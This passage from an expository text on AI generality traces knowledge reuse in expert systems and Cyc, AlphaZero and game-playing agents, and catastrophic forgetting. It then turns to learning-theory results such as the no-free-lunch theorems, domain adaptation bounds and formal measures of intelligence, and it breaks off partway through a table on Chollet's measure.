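SACON handled a much harder problem than a silent horn. Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* describes how it advised engineers who wanted to simulate the behavior of a structure, such as metal fatigue in an airplane wing. The simulation program had so many options that an engineer needed about a year to learn them all. SACON asked about the structure and its loads, then recommended one of 36 kinds of analysis.

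SACON's builders reused the rule format, the backward reasoning, and the facilities for asking questions and explaining answers without significant reprogramming. They didn't use the certainty mechanism, because SACON's rules produced worst-case estimates that could be treated as definite. They also had to remove a little medical wording from the prompts.

SACON's builders had to write all of its knowledge from scratch. Under one rule, for instance, a metal part will suffer fatigue if its stress is above 0.9 on a relative scale, it goes through 1,000 to 10,000 cycles of loading, and the engineer can tolerate an error of 5 to 30%. Nothing in Mycin could have helped them write this rule. The table compares SACON with CLOT, a prototype adviser on bleeding disorders that a team built later with the same kit.

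| | SACON | CLOT |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 170 | 63 |
| Parameters (the facts that rules refer to) | About 140 | 50 |
| Source of the knowledge | An expert on the simulation program | A third-year medical student |
| Labor | About four person-months | About 60 person-hours |
| Average time per rule | About 4 hours | About 1 hour |

Part of the fall from four hours to one was probably the kind of productivity gain that Hayes-Roth could not find, since the kit's tools for entering and checking rules had improved a good deal in between. But the comparison leaves out most of what Hayes-Roth counted as fitting. No expert physician had yet refined CLOT's rules, and Bennett and Engelmore expected that work to be arduous. The estimate for SACON excludes meetings and the work of formulating the problem, and neither figure covers getting a program into daily use in a hospital or an engineering firm.

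EMYCIN saved its users from having to write an inference engine. Some experience from Mycin also carried over. Bennett and Engelmore describe knowledge engineers who knew nothing about a new subject and began to make sense of it by recalling what they had done in Mycin. But every new subject still needed its own rules, and EMYCIN suited only work that resembled a consultation, in which a program asks questions and picks an answer from a list its builders drew up in advance.

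Even a closely related task could need many new rules. XCON, the program that configured computers for DEC, started with rules mainly for one model, the VAX-11/780. DEC later extended it to other machines, including the more complicated PDP-11 family. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that the first prototype had roughly 750 rules and that DEC later added about 2,500. Some 35% of the additions, or about 875 rules, dealt with new types of computer, which was more than the whole prototype had contained.

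### What the rules left out

Mycin's rules held expert knowledge of blood infections, but they could not answer some other medical questions about the same patients. For example, Mycin could not help a hospital administrator predict when a patient with a blood infection would be ready to go home.

McCarthy explained why by listing what Mycin could hold information about, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Mycin collected facts about the current patient but could not compare patients, so it would have been hard to modify the program to learn from its cases. It also could not represent events in time. McCarthy later remarked that a doctor could not tell it that yesterday's patient had died and ask what to do for a patient with the same symptoms today.

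These gaps could matter within Mycin's own specialty. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, Mycin recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. McCarthy expected any physician to know that the diarrhea also needs treatment, so he thought Mycin did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had it.

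The gaps were much more serious for a different task. *Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984), a later part of the same lecture, points out that the doctors who supplied the rules had considered what each treatment would do to a patient, but the rules recorded only the treatment they chose. A program that predicts when patients can leave the hospital needs the doctors' reasoning about those effects, and rearranging the rules will not recover it.

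McCarthy traced the problem to the form of the rules. People know that two objects often make a noise when they collide. They can use that one fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or predict that an intruder who steps on gravel will make the dog bark. A rule in an expert system holds a fact only as a step in a particular procedure, so each new use needs another rule.

The same thing happens in ordinary software, such as Bobrow and colleagues' example of a payroll program that contains a good deal of tax law but cannot give tax advice unless somebody recodes it. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey found that Mycin's rules also contained an implicit strategy for diagnosis and implicit models of disease. He argued that stating these explicitly would make the system easier to understand and modify.

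Researchers built programs that reasoned from underlying principles. Sophie, which Bobrow and colleagues describe, used the same knowledge of how a device works both to simulate it and to find its faults. Such programs could use their knowledge for several purposes, but they moved toward a solution in very small steps and were usually too slow for practical work, so in 1986 only researchers used them.

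### Common sense, written once

If every program needs to know that death is permanent, it seems wasteful for each team to write this down again. In 1989 McCarthy wished for a general database of such facts that any program could use. Doug Lenat had been building one, called Cyc, since 1984. He reasoned that people in unexpected situations rely on more and more general knowledge when their expertise doesn't help, and Cyc was meant to give programs that general knowledge.

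Lenat (1995), *CYC: a large-scale investment in knowledge infrastructure*, gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter while half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because their writers assume that readers know them. By 1995 the project had taken a person-century of work, and its staff had written about a million assertions by hand. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 12 minutes per assertion, compared with four hours per rule in SACON. The two are not really comparable, since a fact about peanut butter needs no expert, but the figure makes it easier to see why Lenat thought the job feasible. A philosophical critique, *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, was much less hopeful, and described five years spent mainly on Cyc's basic categories as having "hardly scratched the surface".

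In the late 1990s DARPA paid for a direct test of whether such knowledge was reusable. Its High-Performance Knowledge Bases project had a budget of $34 million over three years, and Hayes-Roth's company led one of the two main teams. The teams' programs had to answer an analyst's questions about an international crisis, such as what risks Iran would run by attacking targets in Saudi Arabia. The teams received about 3,000 of Cyc's most general terms to start with, but did not see the exact test questions in advance.

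*Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* (Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues, 1999) found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others. *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) then followed one group at the research institute SRI through two years of work. The material from Cyc already contained 22% of the terms the group needed to describe categories and relations, and 29% of the terms in its if-then statements.

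One test question was whether Iran had launched ballistic missiles in wartime since the fall of the Shah. Cyc supplied the category of weapons, the relations that link an action to its performer and to the device used, and a way to say that one thing starts after another ends. The group had to add the concepts of ballistic missiles and the Shah's reign.

The group reused vocabulary but no if-then rules. The 3,000-term package had none, and a larger portion of Cyc that included rules was available, but the group did not use them. Chaudhri and colleagues expected differences in representation to cause more trouble with rules than with categories.

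Such differences had already caused trouble. The engineers had to translate Cyc's notation, study how its categories were organized, extract the part they needed and convert some of it to another form. For instance, Cyc treated "mother" as a relation between two people, while SRI's reasoning program worked better with a function that gives each person exactly one mother. When SRI and a Stanford group combined their work, they discovered that they had represented support for a terrorist attack in two incompatible ways, and they had to meet to choose one. Chaudhri and colleagues add that knowledge engineers prefer their own representations to other people's.

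They considered the exact percentages less important than the finding that reuse was possible at all, since nobody had designed Cyc's terms for this application. That is fair, but a team that finds a fifth of its vocabulary ready-made may save far less than a fifth of its time, especially if it first has to learn someone else's categories.

Cyc eventually reached paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one case in which it detected possible insider dealing from an organizational chart that placed two people side by side several years earlier. Cyc already contained the general knowledge that people who sit next to each other know each other, which it could use at a bank as well as anywhere. But for each new customer, Cyc's staff still had to interview the experts, read the organization's documents and add what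 they learned.

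## Do programs that teach themselves a game carry anything over to the next?

Cyc depended on people to write its knowledge down. In 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind showed that a program could learn board games without this. Its program AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games or advice, and learned to beat a leading program at each. DeepMind used the same learning method to train a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game.

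### How AlphaZero learns a game

A neural network is a very long formula that turns one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the numbers inside the formula, called weights, until the output improves. AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for every possible move and a value between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The probabilities indicate which moves to examine first, and the value does the job of Deep Blue's evaluation function. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started each network with random weights, so its first games were random too.

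Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network estimates that position's value. The search favors moves that have a high probability according to the network, have led to good positions so far, and have been tried only a few times. AlphaZero averages the values, so errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax would pass the network's largest error up to the current position.

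The program plays both sides until the game ends, choosing moves in proportion to how often the search tried them. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its value estimate closer to the actual result.

Suppose that the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and values the position at 0.1. The search tries the moves 160, 560 and 80 times, or in proportions of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the program goes on to win. Training reduces the quantity

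(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result, v the network's value, π the search's proportions, p the network's probabilities and θ the weights. The first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is 1.14, and would fall to 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's proportions. The third merely discourages large weights.

The search can improve on the network's choices by looking ahead, and the network learns to make those better choices without looking ahead. The next search therefore starts from a better network. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, and the reward comes entirely from the game's rules, which determine who has won.

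### One method and three networks

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played only Go and used two facts about the game. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight training examples. Its design also treated every game as ending in a win or a loss. Neither fact holds in chess, where pawns move in one direction and many games end in draws. DeepMind removed both features to make the method more general.

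For all three games, Silver and colleagues used the same network design, search settings and learning schedule, with 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each. They still had to supply each game's rules, the layout of the inputs and outputs, and a limit on game length. They also adjusted the random noise that makes the program try unlikely moves, scaling it to the usual number of legal moves in each game. An input plane in the table is a grid the size of the board, which might mark where a player's knights stand.

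| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input planes | 119 (8×8) | 362 (9×9) | 17 (19×19) |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training |
| Won, drawn, lost (of 100) | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

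In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Their match shows that learning could replace the parts of Deep Blue that were least useful elsewhere, its evaluation function and opening book. During training, AlphaZero found all twelve of the most popular human openings without seeing a human game. The match is not a clean comparison of learning with hand-written knowledge, though, because the two programs ran on very different hardware.

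Each game still had its own network, trained from random weights, so a chess network gave no head start on Go. The training used 5,000 of Google's specialized processors to play the games and 64 newer ones to adjust the weights. If all 5,000 ran throughout, they used 45,000 processor-hours for chess and 170,000 for Go. In the cost formula, the human labor of adapting the method (part of a) had become small, but every new game required a large amount of computing again.

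AlphaZero's search, like Deep Blue's, depended on the rules of the game. MuZero, which DeepMind described in Nature in 2020, learned to predict the effects of moves. One part of its network turns the position into a list of numbers, another predicts how that list and the reward will change after a move, and a third gives move probabilities and a value. The search then runs on these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new standard on 57 Atari video games. It still needed to be given the outcomes of games and the legal moves in the current position. DeepMind also trained a new network for every game.

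DeepMind's first Atari agent already had the same division between method and network. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games until 2013, when this agent learned from the pixels on the screen. It played seven games, three at expert level, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). A version published in Nature in 2015 played 49 games. The design and settings were the same for every game, but each game had its own weights. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that DreamerV3, a later system, extended this pattern to more than 150 tasks.

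These methods transfer much further than alpha-beta search, but they need a setting in which a program can fail millions of times without doing much harm. Chelsea Finn, then a robotics researcher at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that all the results up to then came from worlds that a computer could simulate perfectly. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalize readily, calling games "a very, very unusual thing." In medicine, even a version of MuZero that didn't need to be given the rules would still lack an agreed score to learn from, and it could hardly practice on tens of millions of patients.

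### Why training on a second game destroys the first

A chess network cannot play Go, most obviously because a Go position does not fit its input, which consists of 119 grids of 8 by 8. Also, none of its 4,672 outputs means "place a stone here". A programmer could replace the first and last layers and keep the middle, but the middle has learned to detect patterns that matter in chess, such as an exposed king, which has no equivalent in Go.

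Two games can also have identical inputs and outputs and still conflict. In giveaway checkers, the pieces move as in ordinary checkers, but a player wins by losing them all. A network with a single weight, w, might value a position at w times the player's lead in pieces. If the correct value of a one-piece lead is +1 in checkers and −1 in giveaway checkers, training on checkers brings w to 1.

The programmer now trains the network only on giveaway checkers. The squared error is (w + 1)², and each step moves w against its slope. With a step size of 0.25, this subtracts 0.5 × (w + 1) from w.

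| Steps of giveaway training | w | Squared error, giveaway | Squared error, checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 0.06 | 3.06 |

As the network learns the second game, it loses its ability to play the first. The error that training reduces has no term for checkers, so training does not preserve the old value of w. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It is severe negative transfer from the new task to the old one.

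Training on both games together does not help a network this small, because the best compromise is w = 0, which is wrong in both. The network needs a second weight, u, that is added to w only in giveaway checkers. Then w = 1 and u = −2 is correct for both games. But the programmer still has to mix the games in training. With giveaway examples alone, both weights shift by the same amount, to w = 0 and u = −1, and the network again gives a piece no value in checkers.

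Large networks can still lose old abilities when they are trained on a new task, despite having many weights and the usual precaution of mixing in earlier kinds of training data. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, to play video games with a keyboard and mouse. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. To preserve Gemini's other abilities, the team mixed in some data similar to what it was originally trained on, then compared the fine-tuned model's test scores with those of the unmodified model.

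| Test | Change after imitating human play | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression. It is minor compared with the complete loss of conversational ability that other researchers have seen after training on actions alone. But a quarter of the mathematics score is still a large loss from learning to use a keyboard, even if the model later recovered part of it.

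### Small changes to a familiar game

In Breakout, an Atari game, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A person who can play it would hardly notice if the paddle were a few pixels higher. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested how well a network plays after such changes. They trained A3C, a successor to DeepMind's first Atari agent, on 200,000 frames of the standard game, then had it play altered versions without further training. They compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and plans backward from a reward.

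| Change to the game | A3C | A3C, with objects labeled | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks reappear in random places | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| No bricks, three balls to keep in play | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network scored 36.33 on the standard game, so moving the paddle did not hurt its performance. A3C's low scores suggest that it had learned which movements work in one layout, rather than that the paddle sends the ball back. But Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game, so their table doesn't show how much of its skill it lost. Its scores also varied widely, by about 20 points either way with the raised paddle. The Schema Network also had help, because it received a ready-made list of objects instead of the raw image. When A3C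 received the same information, it did much better with the raised paddle but hardly any better with the reappearing bricks.

A3C had seen only one layout, which leaves open whether more variety would have helped. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could make as many as they wanted. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. Every agent had the same three-layer network design as DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent and practiced for 256 million time steps, however many levels it trained on.

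| Levels in training | Success on those levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% |

After training on 100 levels, the agent was nearly perfect on those levels but failed a third of the new ones, although both had the same rules, controls and goal. The amount of practice was constant, so the improvement further down the table comes from the variety of levels. A larger network did no better on new levels after training on 100, but reached 96% after training on 4,000. In a maze game, the agent did as well on new mazes as on old ones only after training on about 128,000.

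These results make the Breakout failures look less like a fixed limit of neural networks. An agent that can memorize its training levels can do well on them without learning much that applies elsewhere, and 16,000 levels are much harder to memorize than 100. But the new levels were from the same game, CoinRun, so success on them is near transfer at best.

### One network for many games

Researchers next varied the games themselves. In 2018, DeepMind released IMPALA, which could learn 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional levels, and Quanta Magazine reported that time spent on one game seemed to help it with others. In 2022, Gato used one set of weights for Atari games, robotics and language. That same year, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned 41 Atari games together and was then fine-tuned on five others.

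A single network that plays 41 games is more general than 41 separate networks, but it may have learned 41 separate skills. To test whether anything carries over, researchers have to leave a game out of training, then compare the trained network with a fresh one on that game. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) did this for two games in *NitroGen*. Their network learned to imitate people from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. The videos showed the player's controller on screen, so a program could read which buttons the player pressed. All the games shared one output format, a standard gamepad, which removed the problem of different games having different sets of moves.

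Magne and colleagues left one game out of this first, broad training (pretraining), then fine-tuned the network on it. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design from random weights, with the same data on the new game and the same computing time. The pretrained network completed an average of 10% more tasks in a dungeon game seen from above and 25% more in a three-dimensional action game. They suspect that pretraining helped less in the dungeon game because games in that style were rarer in the videos.

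These percentages are relative, so a 25% gain would raise a success rate of 40% to 50%. The kind of task made an even larger difference. With 30 hours of play from the action game, pretraining improved combat by 52% and navigation by 25%, but tasks specific to that game by only 5%. The network had evidently learned what action games have in common, but still had to learn the rest from the new game, much as a network without pretraining would.

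The survey by Luo and colleagues describes a larger experiment with a similar result. It compared 120 combinations of data volume, variety of game worlds and model size. More variety helped in related worlds but did little in very different ones. Early in training, performance improved almost everywhere, apparently because the model was learning to use the controls. Later gains appeared only in the worlds it trained on and others like them. In a separate test with browser games, a small model that had learned from two or three games tried two new ones. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 attempts in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, while the other methods managed at most 19 and 12. On a longer second task, every method failed all 30 times.

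SIMA 2, the Gemini model that lost some of its mathematics, could already read and reason before it played any games. Its makers trained it on ten virtual worlds and tested it on two others. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game from 2024, and the other was Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. SIMA 2 succeeded in at least some attempts at 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task. The earlier SIMA 1, which was not built on a language model like Gemini, managed two. The tests were also hard for people who had never played either game. On their first attempts, they succeeded on about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks.

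Without training on games, the version of Gemini inside SIMA 2 completed 3.2% of tasks in the ten training worlds, and a larger version completed 7.0%, so general knowledge was not enough by itself. After training, SIMA 2 could improve further at ASKA without human demonstrations. Gemini scored recordings of SIMA 2's attempts, and SIMA 2 trained on them until its average score on a fixed set of tasks passed the threshold for success. The SIMA Team did not compare this with an untrained network learning the same game, so the experiment shows that SIMA 2 can learn a new game but not how much time its training on earlier games saved.

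*Game-TARS* (2025) reports that another agent trained on many games beat human newcomers at two simple browser games it had never seen. The figures are the best of five runs, and the game paused while the agent computed its next move. Pausing matters a lot for large models. In a test described by Luo and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 52 points on four game benchmarks with pauses and 17.6 without them. A much smaller model trained specially on games dropped only from about 34 to 29.5. The general model made better decisions, but often too late for a live game.

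A model can avoid this problem by writing programs that play for it. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a general-purpose model one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Nobody had built the model for Minecraft, assigned roles to the copies or written them a plan. The copies divided the work through the game's chat, wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

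This was one run at the Easy setting, and the agents used Mineflayer, a library that lets a program control a Minecraft player without the keyboard and mouse. The model's original training had also presumably included a lot of text about Minecraft, whereas AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess. The 2,783 programs the system wrote are narrow and would be useless in ASKA, but the same finished system could have spent those 27 hours on ordinary software.

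## When can learning one task help with another?

Practicing many games helped programs mostly with new games that resembled the ones they had practiced. Learning theory partly explains this. A learner can go beyond its examples only by making assumptions about the world, and an assumption that suits one task may be wrong for another.

### No learner is best at everything

Suppose a program has to label emails as spam or not spam, only five different emails exist, and it has the correct labels for three of them. There are 2^5 = 32 ways to label five emails. Four of these match the known labels, and the next email is spam in two of those four. If all 32 were equally likely to begin with, the program has a 50% chance of labeling the next email correctly, whatever method it uses to learn from the first three.

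This is a small case of a "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert published the first such theorems, about learning from examples, in 1996. The following year Wolpert and Macready added one about optimization, the search for the lowest or highest value of some quantity. All methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method that looks for the lowest point in a landscape by walking downhill does no better, on average, than one that walks uphill.

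*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the learning version by counting. If there are n cases with k possible labels each, and the learner has seen the labels of m cases, then k^(n−m) rules fit what it has seen. Of those rules, k^(n−m−1) give any particular label to any unseen case, so each label has a probability of 1/k.

In one example, a rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with the numbers starting again at 0 after 18, also fits the examples, and it turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0, so the three examples alone give no reason to prefer 0.

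Experience with earlier tasks doesn't remove the difficulty. If each email user may have any of the 32 sets of preferences, and every sequence of users is equally likely, a program that knows the complete preferences of a thousand users can't predict the next user's. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about evolution. Suppose each creature is born with a fixed rule and dies on the first day it gives a wrong answer. After three days, all the survivors have rules that give the right answers for 4, 8 and 11. But if the first generation held every possible rule in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gets through the fourth day.

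Even the usual way of choosing between learning methods, which is to test them on held-out data and keep the best one, rests on an assumption. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) points out that keeping the worst one would give better results on as many possible problems as it would give worse results. Nobody does this, so researchers evidently believe that the world favors methods that have already succeeded, although Wolpert says nobody has managed to state this belief precisely.

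### Why general intelligence is still possible

Wolpert used equal likelihood as a mathematical tool, not as a claim that all problems really are equally likely. His main result is a formula for any set of likelihoods. It multiplies the chance of meeting each possible problem by how well the method does on it, then adds up the results.

For example, one learner might always predict that a pattern will continue, and another that it will reverse. If patterns continue 90% of the time, the first learner is right 90% of the time and the second 10%. If patterns continue half the time, both are right half the time. A method's performance depends on how well its assumptions match the problems it is given. The assumptions in Deep Blue's evaluation function matched chess extremely well but did not match any other task.

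A general system therefore only needs assumptions that hold across the tasks people care about, which is possible if those tasks have something in common. It does not have to beat chance on every conceivable problem. Wolpert warns that someone who defends a method has to argue that it suits the likelier problems, and not just observe that real problems are not all equally likely.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems mostly have low Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. Random data almost never have low complexity. Fewer than one random string in a million has a program at least 21 bits (less than three characters of text) shorter than itself. The no-free-lunch average consists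 almost entirely of such patternless problems, on which nobody could learn anything. Real data sets compress well, and Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks favor simple patterns too.

They tested this with networks designed to recognize images. They arranged tables of data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements as pictures, with one pixel for each column, although nothing in the tables had a position in space. The networks learned to predict unseen cases, and a mathematical guarantee based on the networks' simplicity accounted for most of their success. The design evidently contains assumptions that are also useful for data very unlike photographs. But the researchers trained the networks on the tables, so this is evidence that a method can carry over to a new task, as AlphaZero's did from chess to Go, not that an already trained system can.

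Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument of this type by saying that assuming short programs are more likely means choosing one particular set of likelihoods, which is consistent with his theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues add that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so almost any preference can pass for a preference for simplicity. They suggest measuring length relative to everything the learner already has access to. For someone who owns a copy of Hamlet, for example, the words "text of Hamlet" are an adequate description of the play. The researchers also prove that another predictor can do much better than an ideal learner of this kind only if that predictor's code already contains information about the answers. No computer can run the ideal learner, but the idea suggests that earlier tasks might help with later ones by supplying pieces from which the learner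 can build a shorter description of the next rule.

One system can be both more general and more skillful than another on real tasks, although the theorems can seem to imply that a more general system must be less skillful. A graph in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) shows a general-purpose classifier that does moderately well on all kinds of problem, with the same average as every other classifier. But that average includes an enormous number of problems that nobody will ever meet, so a system that does better on real tasks can have the same average by doing worse on noise.

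### How far a learned rule can be trusted elsewhere

Shared structure is a matter of degree, and for one simple kind of transfer there is a formula for how much is enough. Suppose that a company trains a spam filter on one user's mail and installs it for another user, who has not labeled any emails. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the filter's errors for the new user:

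new error ≤ old error + difference between the data + error of the best single rule

The term for the difference between the data depends on how often two rules disagree about each user's mail. It is the largest gap between how often they disagree about the old user's mail and how often they disagree about the new user's, for any pair of rules the learner could have chosen. The last term is the error rate on the old mail plus the error rate on the new mail, for the one rule that works best for both users together.

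If the filter is wrong about 5% of the old mail, the data differ by 10%, and the best single rule has a combined error of 2%, then the filter will be wrong about at most 5 + 10 + 2 = 17% of the new mail.

The proof compares the filter with the best single rule. Say that this rule is wrong about 1% of each user's mail, which makes up the 2%. Wherever it disagrees with the filter, one of them must be wrong, so on the old mail they disagree about at most 5 + 1 = 6% of emails. On the new mail they can disagree about at most 10 points more, or 16%. The filter makes a mistake there only if the rule does too or the two disagree, which gives 16 + 1 = 17%. (The full theorem has another term for the uncertainty of measuring the difference from a limited sample.)

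A learner can estimate the difference without any labels. It trains a second classifier to guess which user an email belongs to, and if this classifier does hardly better than chance, the two users' mail is similar. The learner cannot measure the last term this way, and that term can ruin transfer by itself. For example, the same positions may come up in checkers and giveaway checkers, so the data need not differ at all. But if the side that is ahead in one game is always behind in the other, a rule that misjudges 1% of positions in one game misjudges 99% in the other. The two error rates add up to 100% for every rule, so the last term is 100% and the formula guarantees nothing.

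Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon product reviews. They trained classifiers to tell favorable reviews from unfavorable ones for products such as books or kitchen equipment, then ran them on clothing reviews. Reviewers use different words for different products, but one rule probably works well for all of them, since "waste of money" is a complaint about any product. As the theory predicts, classifiers made more errors on clothing when they had learned from less similar reviews. But the limit was useless as a numerical guarantee, because for books and DVDs the estimated difference alone was well above 50%, the error rate of tossing a coin.

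The theory also indicates that old data help most when labeled examples of the new task are scarce. In a calculation with figures close to those for the reviews, a learner with more than about 3,130 labeled examples of the new kind got the best guarantee by ignoring the old data, even if the supply was unlimited. Old data always introduce some error, which the learner can avoid once it has enough new examples.

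In all these cases the data change but the task stays the same. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, distinguish this from two other situations. The task may change while the data stay the same, as when a program that finds spam in a mailbox has to find hoaxes there instead. Or both may change, as when a program that finds spam in emails has to find hoaxes on web pages. Redko and colleagues think most of the practical need for transfer is in cases where only the data change, which the formula covers. Hayes-Roth's complaint, however, was about moving to another task.

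The formula also assumes that the old and new problems have the same form of input and the same possible answers, which is not true of chess and medical diagnosis. A chess program takes in positions and outputs moves, while a diagnostic program takes in symptoms and outputs diseases. The chess program can't produce even a wrong diagnosis, so it has no error rate on patients for the formula to limit.

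A researcher could describe both tasks in a common format, as Magne and colleagues did for more than 1,000 games with a standard gamepad. The formula would then apply, but success on the first task still wouldn't guarantee success on the second. A flexible learner might well contain a single rule that is good at both chess and diagnosis, which makes the last term small. But it would also contain pairs of rules that give the same answer for every chess position and different answers for every patient, which raises the difference between the data to 100%. This doesn't prove that far transfer is impossible, since a system may make far fewer errors than the upper limit allows.

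### Legg and Hutter's measure

Researchers who compare whole systems need a measure of generality that covers many tasks at once. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (a co-author of the 2026 proof above) condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula, which Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, explain:

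intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment includes whatever responds to the system's actions, such as an opponent, and the rules that decide the system's reward. V is the total reward the system can expect in that environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

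The table applies the formula to two systems in three environments, using invented figures. One system is moderately good at everything, and the other plays perfect chess but can do nothing else.

| Environment | K | Weight | General system's reward | Chess engine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Small maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.6 | 1 |
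| Weighted total | | | 0.226 | 0.001 |

The general system scores more than 200 times as high as the engine, although it is worse at chess. The real gap would be far larger, because describing chess takes more than ten bits. If the shortest description took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add about 10^−301 to the engine's score.

The formula can rank systems only because it gives simpler environments more weight. Equal positive weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to one. With equal weights on a finite set of all possible problems, every system would get the same score, by the no-free-lunch result. Which environments count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

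Schaul and colleagues point out two limitations. First, no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can calculate the score. Second, the formula ignores time and memory, so two systems that act identically get the same score even if one would take forever to choose its first move. A short minimax program that searched every possible chess game to its end would therefore outscore Deep Blue at chess, though no computer could finish the search.

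They proposed a practical substitute that tests a system on a random sample of games with a time limit. The system would first practice without earning points, then choose when scoring starts. They included the practice period because it is debatable whether intelligence lies in average performance or in the ability to improve.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet holds that intelligence is the ability to improve, and that no amount of skill can demonstrate it. Builders can give a system skill by programming in what they know about a task or by training it on unlimited data. Chollet imagines a system that uses a table of situations from a video game, each stored with a good response. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, it could master any game that supplies endless data, but adding entries would not make it better at dealing with anything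 new.

His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to win. The system also played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills:

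intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × G / (P + E)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
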